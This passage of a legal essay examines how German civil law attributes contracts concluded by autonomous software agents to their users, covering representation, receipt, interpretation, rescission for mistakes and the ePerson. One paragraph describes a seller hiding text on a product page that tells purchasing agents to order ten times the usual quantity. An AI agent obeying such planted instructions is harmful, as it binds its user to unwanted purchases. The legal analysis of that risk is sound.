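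This reply succeeds, but only because Linardatos uses representation as a guide. Anyone who applies §§ 164 ff. BGB by analogy has to explain why a program's output is a declaration at all, and Auer's comparison with Münchhausen is aimed at that explanation. Linardatos can use the risk principle to explain this instead. He then needs the functional will only to show that the rules on representatives fit better than the rules on messengers.

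The objection based on § 165 BGB is that a representative needs at least limited legal capacity, which software lacks. Linke considers this circular, because lawyers turn to an analogy precisely when the rules do not apply directly, and here they do not apply directly because software lacks capacity. The same lack therefore cannot be a reason to reject the analogy. He would instead compare what human and algorithmic representatives do, and consider what follows from treating them alike.

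The purpose of § 165 BGB supports Linardatos's argument. The provision allows minors to represent others because the contract binds the principal and does not harm the minor. A principal who sends an inexperienced buyer bears the risk of a bad purchase. The same reasoning applies to software, which needs even less protection than a minor.

The lower limit is more difficult. If a restaurant owner lets a five-year-old choose the wine, the child's choice does not bind the owner, so it seems odd that an equally incompetent program's choice should. One could require the program to be fit for its task, but then the supplier would lose the contract because the chain had bought bad software, which the supplier cannot inspect. A model based on risk therefore has to drop the lower limit. Linardatos can justify this for companies, which choose their software and can test it, but the law of representation,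 his guide, gives him no direct support because the BGB sets a lower limit.

The objection based on § 179 BGB is that the counterparty loses an important protection, because it can hold liable a human representative who acts without authority, but not a program that has no money. Linardatos first examines why representatives are liable and then draws conclusions for autonomous systems.

Under the BGB, representation does not depend on the representative's ability to pay, though that ability is useful to the counterparty. Under § 179, a minor who acts without authority is not liable unless their legal representative had consented to their acting. The legislature therefore accepted representation by people from whom the counterparty may get nothing. The provision does not guarantee payment by adults either, since they may be bankrupt.

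That refutes the claim that software cannot stand in a representative's place, but it does not compensate the supplier. Cases of minors acting without authority are rare, whereas software can never pay, so a model that simply left out § 179 BGB would shift a considerable risk to counterparties. Under Linardatos's reasoning, the user would probably be liable, having chosen the system and set its limits. The risk principle supports this, although the user would then bear a liability that the BGB places on someone else.

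### The will to act and awareness of declaring

Linardatos returns to the functional will to act when he works out the consequences of his model. Applied to software, it would separate what the system chose while performing its task from what merely happened to it. The system has chosen nothing if a power surge sends off a half-finished order or a hacker types an order into the chain's account. But an agent that reads a misleading product page and buys the wrong oil has still made a choice.

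Awareness of declaring is harder to transfer, because software does not know that its messages have legal significance. Bauer and Wettig tried to use § 166 BGB to attribute knowledge of the terms the system had negotiated to the user, so that the user's awareness would have a definite content. According to Linke, critics replied that this confuses knowing something with wanting it. For example, if a manager learns on Monday what the system ordered on Sunday, that does not mean the manager decided to order it.

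In the savings bank case of 1984, the court accepted carelessness in place of actual awareness of declaring. Linardatos seems to go further and replace carelessness with risk. The chain would then have to answer for the order even if it could not have foreseen it with proper care. His index suggests this reading, since it lists awareness of declaring and the risk principle on the same page, directly after a page on self-determination and the ground of attribution.

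This leaves open what remains of private autonomy, which Denga calls the first ground of attribution in the law of declarations. The next entry in Linardatos's index, on a legal effect based on a person's will ("voluntative Geltungsanordnung"), suggests a possible answer. The chain did not choose this particular contract, but by deciding to use the system, it consented to the system's orders counting as its own.

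That decision really took place, unlike an invented decision about 4,000 litres of oil, and it meets Neuner's requirement that people take part in legal dealings of their own accord. If the family did not know that their new refrigerator could place orders, risk is the only reason left to hold them to the purchase, and Linardatos's argument is weaker.

### Later work

Linardatos has since written for students, including a 2023 article on artificial intelligence in exam-style civil-law cases. *Recht der Digitalisierung* (Linardatos, Roth-Isigkeit and Rückert, 2025) collects civil, criminal and public law cases based on court decisions, with model solutions. One draws on a ruling by the Higher Regional Court of Düsseldorf on blocking the charging of a car battery by remote access. In that case a person or company still decides to block the charging, so it does not test a theory about declarations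 that no human has decided on.

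## Mistakes, rescission and who bears the loss

After a court establishes whose order it was, it must still decide when the order took effect, what it meant and whether the user can undo it. The amount owed usually depends on these points.

### When a declaration reaches a machine

Under § 130 BGB, a declaration sent to an absent person takes effect when it reaches them. It reaches them once it has entered their sphere of control and the sender can normally expect them to take note of it. A letter that a courier drops into an office letterbox at midnight therefore takes effect the next working morning.

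Konertz and Schönhof treat an autonomous system as a receiving device, like a letterbox. Because the system stores the message, they apply the rules for letters, even though software can reply as fast as a person on the telephone. This affects how long an offer stays open. Under § 147 BGB, an offer to a person who is present can only be accepted immediately, while an offer to an absent person stays open for as long as a reply would ordinarily take. Cornelius, whom they cite, thinks the latter period shrinks to almost zero when a machine answers.

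Suppose the oil supplier's software sends the restaurant chain a counter-offer at 2 a.m. on Sunday and the chain's system accepts it a second later. If the counter-offer counted as received only when staff came in on Monday, the supplier could still withdraw it on Sunday, after the chain had accepted. The letterbox comparison avoids this result only if the supplier can expect the system to process messages at night. The law of representation is simpler, because a declaration made to an authorised representative counts as made to the principal. Linardatos treats receipt as part of his representation model, which implies that the counter-offer reached the chain at 2 a.m.

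Linardatos also considers "Vernehmungsrisiken", the risks that a recipient does not correctly take in what they are told. Konertz and Schönhof argue that software cannot misunderstand a message as a person does. In their view, either the message changed on the way, or the fault lies in the system's behaviour and would recur with the same input. This is less convincing for language-model agents, which may interpret the same ambiguous e-mail differently at different times. Under the risk principle, the recipient would probably be responsible for such misreadings, because the recipient chose to let the agent read the e-mails.

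### Whose understanding counts

The leading case on interpretation is the flight booking decision of 2012 (X ZR 37/12), in which a customer typed "not yet known" into both name fields for a second passenger. The booking form warned that the name had to match the passenger's identity document and that customers could not change it later. The airline's system confirmed the booking and collected the fare, but the airline refused to let the customer add a name later.

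The court asked how a human recipient could understand the entry, not how the automated system was likely to process it. A human reader would have seen that the customer wanted to name the passenger later, which the airline had ruled out. So neither the confirmation nor the payment created a contract for the second seat, and the airline had no right to keep that fare.

Some lawyers take the decision to mean that entries a booking system does not provide for are ineffective. Menke rejects this reading in *Auslegung von Willenserklärungen und Verträgen im automatisierten Geschäftsverkehr*, a dissertation on interpretation in automated business, arguing that the customer's offer was valid and the contract failed only because the airline's automatic confirmation did not accept it. For Menke, an unusual entry in an existing field is also effective if its meaning is clear. But if the customer sends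 data in a field that the form does not contain, the operator cannot be expected to notice it, so it legally arrives only if the system processes it.

The human standard also helps with the newer problem of hidden instructions to purchasing agents. A seller might hide a line of text on a product page that tells agents to order ten times the usual quantity. An agent may obey it, but a human reader would never see it, so it could not become part of the seller's terms. The user still has to deal with the agent's order for the larger quantity. For deliberate deception, Menke points to § 123 BGB, which allows rescission without a duty to compensate the deceiver under § 122. § 123 presupposes that somebody was deceived, so a court would have to accept that misleading the software is enough. Linardatos's comparison with a human representative supports this, because the user could rescind if the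 seller had tricked an employee.

### Four kinds of error

If there was no deception, the user needs a ground for rescission under § 119 or § 120 BGB, and whether one applies depends on where the error arose. Linardatos's book has no entry for mistake or rescission in its contents list or index, though its technical chapter separates faulty algorithms and sensors from surprising results. The conclusions about rescission below are therefore inferred from his model, and he is not known to hold them.

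The simplest error is a wrong input by the user. If a manager types 2,000 instead of 200 and the system puts that figure straight into the order, § 119 allows rescission, as with any typing error. The result changes if the system only uses the figure in a calculation. Someone who enters a stock of 20 cartridges instead of 200 may cause the system to buy too many, but German lawyers usually treat this as a mistake about motive (the company's reason for ordering), which does not entitle the company to rescind.

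A mistyped spending limit is harder to classify. On Linardatos's model, the mistake resembles that of a principal who tells a representative to spend "up to 3,000 euros" but means 300. German authors disagree about whether the principal can still rescind the authority once the representative has used it. If the principal can, the counterparty should at least recover its reliance loss.

The Federal Court of Justice considered a transmission error in the notebook case of January 2005 (VIII ZR 79/04). Ackermann (2013) recounts that an employee of an online seller entered a price of 2,650 euros for a notebook computer in the company's stock management system, but the software transferred it to the website as 245 euros. A customer ordered the computer, and the seller delivered it at that price before noticing the error. The court let the seller rescind. It saw no difference between a person mistyping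 a price and software altering a correct price in transmission. The price on the website was only an invitation to make offers, but the error carried over into the seller's acceptance.

Ackermann criticises the decision as a disguised attribution of mistakes, because the person who had the right price in mind was an employee, not the seller. This criticism is useful for cases involving software, because a court that openly asks whose mistake counts has to turn to § 166 BGB, under which a representative's own state of mind counts.

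Konertz and Schönhof would also allow rescission under § 120 if AI only transmits what a person has decided. They note that lawyers have paid little attention to transmission errors, although data networks often garble messages and correct them using checksums. In all these cases, a user who rescinds must compensate the other side for its reliance loss under § 122.

A flawed calculation inside the system looks similar but usually has a different result. Suppose a programming error makes the system confuse boxes of ten with single cartridges, so that it orders ten times too many. Nobody had fixed a quantity beforehand, whereas in the notebook case a person had fixed the correct price before the software changed it. The error is most like that of a shopkeeper who adds up a column of figures wrongly and then quotes the total. German courts generally treat such a hidden calculation error as a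 mistake about motive, so the order stands.

Users can improve their position by disclosing the calculation behind an order. Menke stresses that if the system expressly states the basis of its order, that basis becomes part of the declaration. An order for "one cartridge for each of our 200 printers, 2,000 in total" is visibly contradictory. The seller may have to read it as an order for 200, and the buyer may not need to rescind.

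The other party's knowledge of the mistake also matters. In a dispute before the OLG Düsseldorf, a higher regional court, an online shop had listed petrol generators at 24 euros each plus VAT. An insulation company sued for delivery of ten, although its managing director had recognised the price as a mistake and the company had no use for generators in its own business. A buyer who knows of the mistake cannot claim reliance loss under § 122 BGB if the seller rescinds. Even without a ground for rescission, the duty of good faith in § 242 BGB can prevent a buyer from exploiting an error it has recognised.

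In the last kind of error, the system works as designed but produces an order that nobody expected, perhaps because it found a low price and stocked up. No human intended anything different, so § 119 BGB does not apply directly, and § 166 BGB doesn't help either, since software has no state of mind. A court following Linardatos could at most compare the order the system selected with the order that went out. The user could rescind if the system selected 200 cartridges and sent an order for 2,000, but not if it selected 2,000, because an employee who deliberately bought that many at a good price would have made a poor decision but no relevant mistake.

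Menke also considers the declaration valid, but on the ground that a general intention covering many future declarations is enough, and the recipient need not investigate whether it extends to this one. Menke requires at least this general intention and rejects attribution on purely objective grounds, because contracts under the BGB are meant to give effect to private autonomy. Konertz and Schönhof hold that an offer of this kind is usually not a declaration, so there is nothing to rescind.

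The user has to prove the error. In the notebook case, the seller could show the price the employee had entered. The user of a learning system needs records of what the system selected before it sent the order, because without them a garbled message can't be distinguished from a bad choice. The user must also rescind without undue delay after discovering the ground for rescission, which the savings bank in the 1984 case failed to do.

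### The bill for 2,000 cartridges

An example shows how much depends on the legal classification. An office allows its purchasing system to buy 200 printer cartridges at up to 30 euros each. The system orders 2,000 at 28 euros. By the time the office notices, the seller has spent 1,500 euros on shipping. The seller expected a profit of 8,000 euros after shipping, and it can take the cartridges back and sell them to someone else.

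| Legal treatment | What the office pays the seller | Who has the cartridges |
|---|---|---|
| The order binds the office | 56,000 euros | The office |
| The office rescinds | 1,500 euros | The seller |
| The system is an unauthorised representative and nobody else is liable | Nothing | The seller |
| The same, but the office answers for the reliance loss | 1,500 euros | The seller |
| The same, but the office answers in full | 9,500 euros in damages, or 56,000 euros if the seller demands performance | The seller, or the office on performance |

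If the order binds the office, it owes 50,400 euros for 1,800 cartridges it did not want. Its loss depends on the resale price. If it resold them at 20 euros each, it would lose 14,400 euros.

Rescission is much cheaper, but the office needs a ground for it. It would have one if a faulty interface had added a zero to an order for 200, but not if the system had chosen the larger quantity. § 122 caps the compensation at what the contract was worth to the seller, though the cap makes no difference here. On the prevailing view, the seller could instead hold the office to the order it meant to place and deliver 200 cartridges for 5,600 euros, because rescission is supposed to correct the mistake, not give the office a general right to change its mind.

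If the system counts as an unauthorised representative, the office can approve the order and pay the full price. If the office refuses and nobody else is liable under § 179 BGB, the seller loses its profit and the 1,500 euros. If the office takes over this liability, as Linardatos's reasoning suggests, the amount depends on whether the representative knew that it lacked authority. A limit of 200 in the software's settings is comparable to a written instruction to an employee, although software does not know anything in the human sense. This suggests full liability, with damages of 9,500 euros. With a vague instruction such as "don't overstock", 1,500 euros seems more appropriate.

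The example also shows that two parts of Linardatos's solution, the law of representation and the risk principle, can conflict. An employee who ignores a limit of 200 does not normally bind the employer to a purchase of 2,000, unless the employer has given the seller reason to believe that the employee had authority. Otherwise, the employer might at most have to take the first 200, if the order can be divided. Following the law of representation closely therefore leads to the results in the lower rows of the table, while the risk principle alone leads to the result in the first row.

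One way to reconcile them is to treat the office's connection of the system to the seller's ordering channel as a sign to the seller that the system has authority. §§ 170 to 172 BGB protect people who rely on authority a principal has announced to them. An internal limit would then not affect a seller who could not see it. This fits Linardatos's argument about who can most easily obtain information. The office would owe 56,000 euros unless the order was so unusual that the seller should have asked about it. This result is again a derivation, and a court that gave more weight to the limits of authority could decide differently.

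On Konertz and Schönhof's view, there would usually be no contract, and the office would return the cartridges. The seller would probably bear the shipping costs unless the office had been careless. They add that a consumer could not rely on § 241a BGB, the rule on unsolicited deliveries, to keep the goods, because the seller delivered them mistakenly believing they had been ordered and the consumer could have recognised the mistake.

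### The UNCITRAL model law

The *UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law drafted for national legislatures, treats surprising orders differently. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, it attributes a system's actions to the person who uses the system to perform them. But the other party may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this.

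Under this rule, a seller who has supplied the office with about 150 cartridges a quarter for years would probably lose the contract, while a new seller who knows nothing about the office would probably keep it. The rule is easier to apply than § 119 BGB because nobody has to find out where in the system the error arose. Its disadvantage is that the seller either keeps the whole contract or cannot rely on it, whereas under § 122 BGB the buyer is released but must compensate the seller for its wasted costs.

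German case law provides little guidance on orders of this kind. According to Menke, the debate about interpretation mainly draws on the flight booking case and older criminal decisions about vending machines. None of these cases involved a system that chose the content of a contract by itself.

### When several systems produce one order

The discussion so far has assumed one user and one system. Suppose instead that the office's agent consults a marketplace's comparison agent, which collects quotes from a dozen sellers' pricing agents. The pricing agents adjust their prices in response to one another, and the marketplace's agent combines the demand of several offices to get a discount. The result is an order for 2,000 cartridges that no single system selected. Each office can argue that the quantity arose in somebody else's sphere of risk.

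Linardatos sees limited room for an ePerson in such situations. He discusses scenarios with strong "Verbund- und Vernetzungsrisiken" (risks that arise when systems work in combination or exchange data), which he separates from the risk that a single system acts unpredictably. He also considers the case where the legislature decides to create a new legal subject for economic or policy reasons. The index places the "machine economy" and individually targeted dynamic pricing in this part of the book, so he probably has in mind markets where software deals mainly with other software.

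In his introduction, Linardatos says the purpose of an artificial legal person, or ePerson, is to channel responsibility and liability in a "one-stop-shop approach". It would have no moral status. In later chapters, he combines state approval with registration and requires either capital or insurance. In the cartridge example, the seller would have one debtor and would not have to find out which of the linked systems caused the order. The companies behind the ePerson would then share the cost among themselves.

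This helps only if the ePerson has enough money. A seller with a claim for 56,000 euros is worse off with an ePerson that has 20,000 euros than with a solvent office. Linardatos recognises this danger at least in his chapter on liability, where he writes that the ePerson is not a means of shielding individuals from liability. A simpler solution in many networks is for the marketplace to state in its terms which participant is the buyer and who bears a surplus. Menke points out that private autonomy allows parties to settle such questions by contract in advance when automation becomes complex.

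Kleiner gives the electronic person a larger role and designs it to take part in legal dealings generally. Kleiner separately addresses who would then have to declare rescission for a mistake. On Linardatos's approach to ordinary purchases, the user declares it as the contracting party. Hawighorst (2026) returns to the debate in *Rechtssubjektivität für Künstliche Intelligenz* and also distinguishes the risk of autonomy from the risk of networking. Hawighorst writes that AI systems are undoubtedly legal objects under current law, so a German court could not treat one as a contracting party.

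Near the end of his book, Linardatos proposes draft legislation, including rules for attributing the conduct of autonomous and interconnected systems. At least some of the proposals seem to concern compensation for damage, because the index lists force majeure on one of the pages containing them, and force majeure is a typical exception to strict liability. He wants to introduce strict liability for users as a fallback where no special rules apply. His solution for contracts appears to need no new legislation, since he defends using the law of representation as a guide within the existing BGB.
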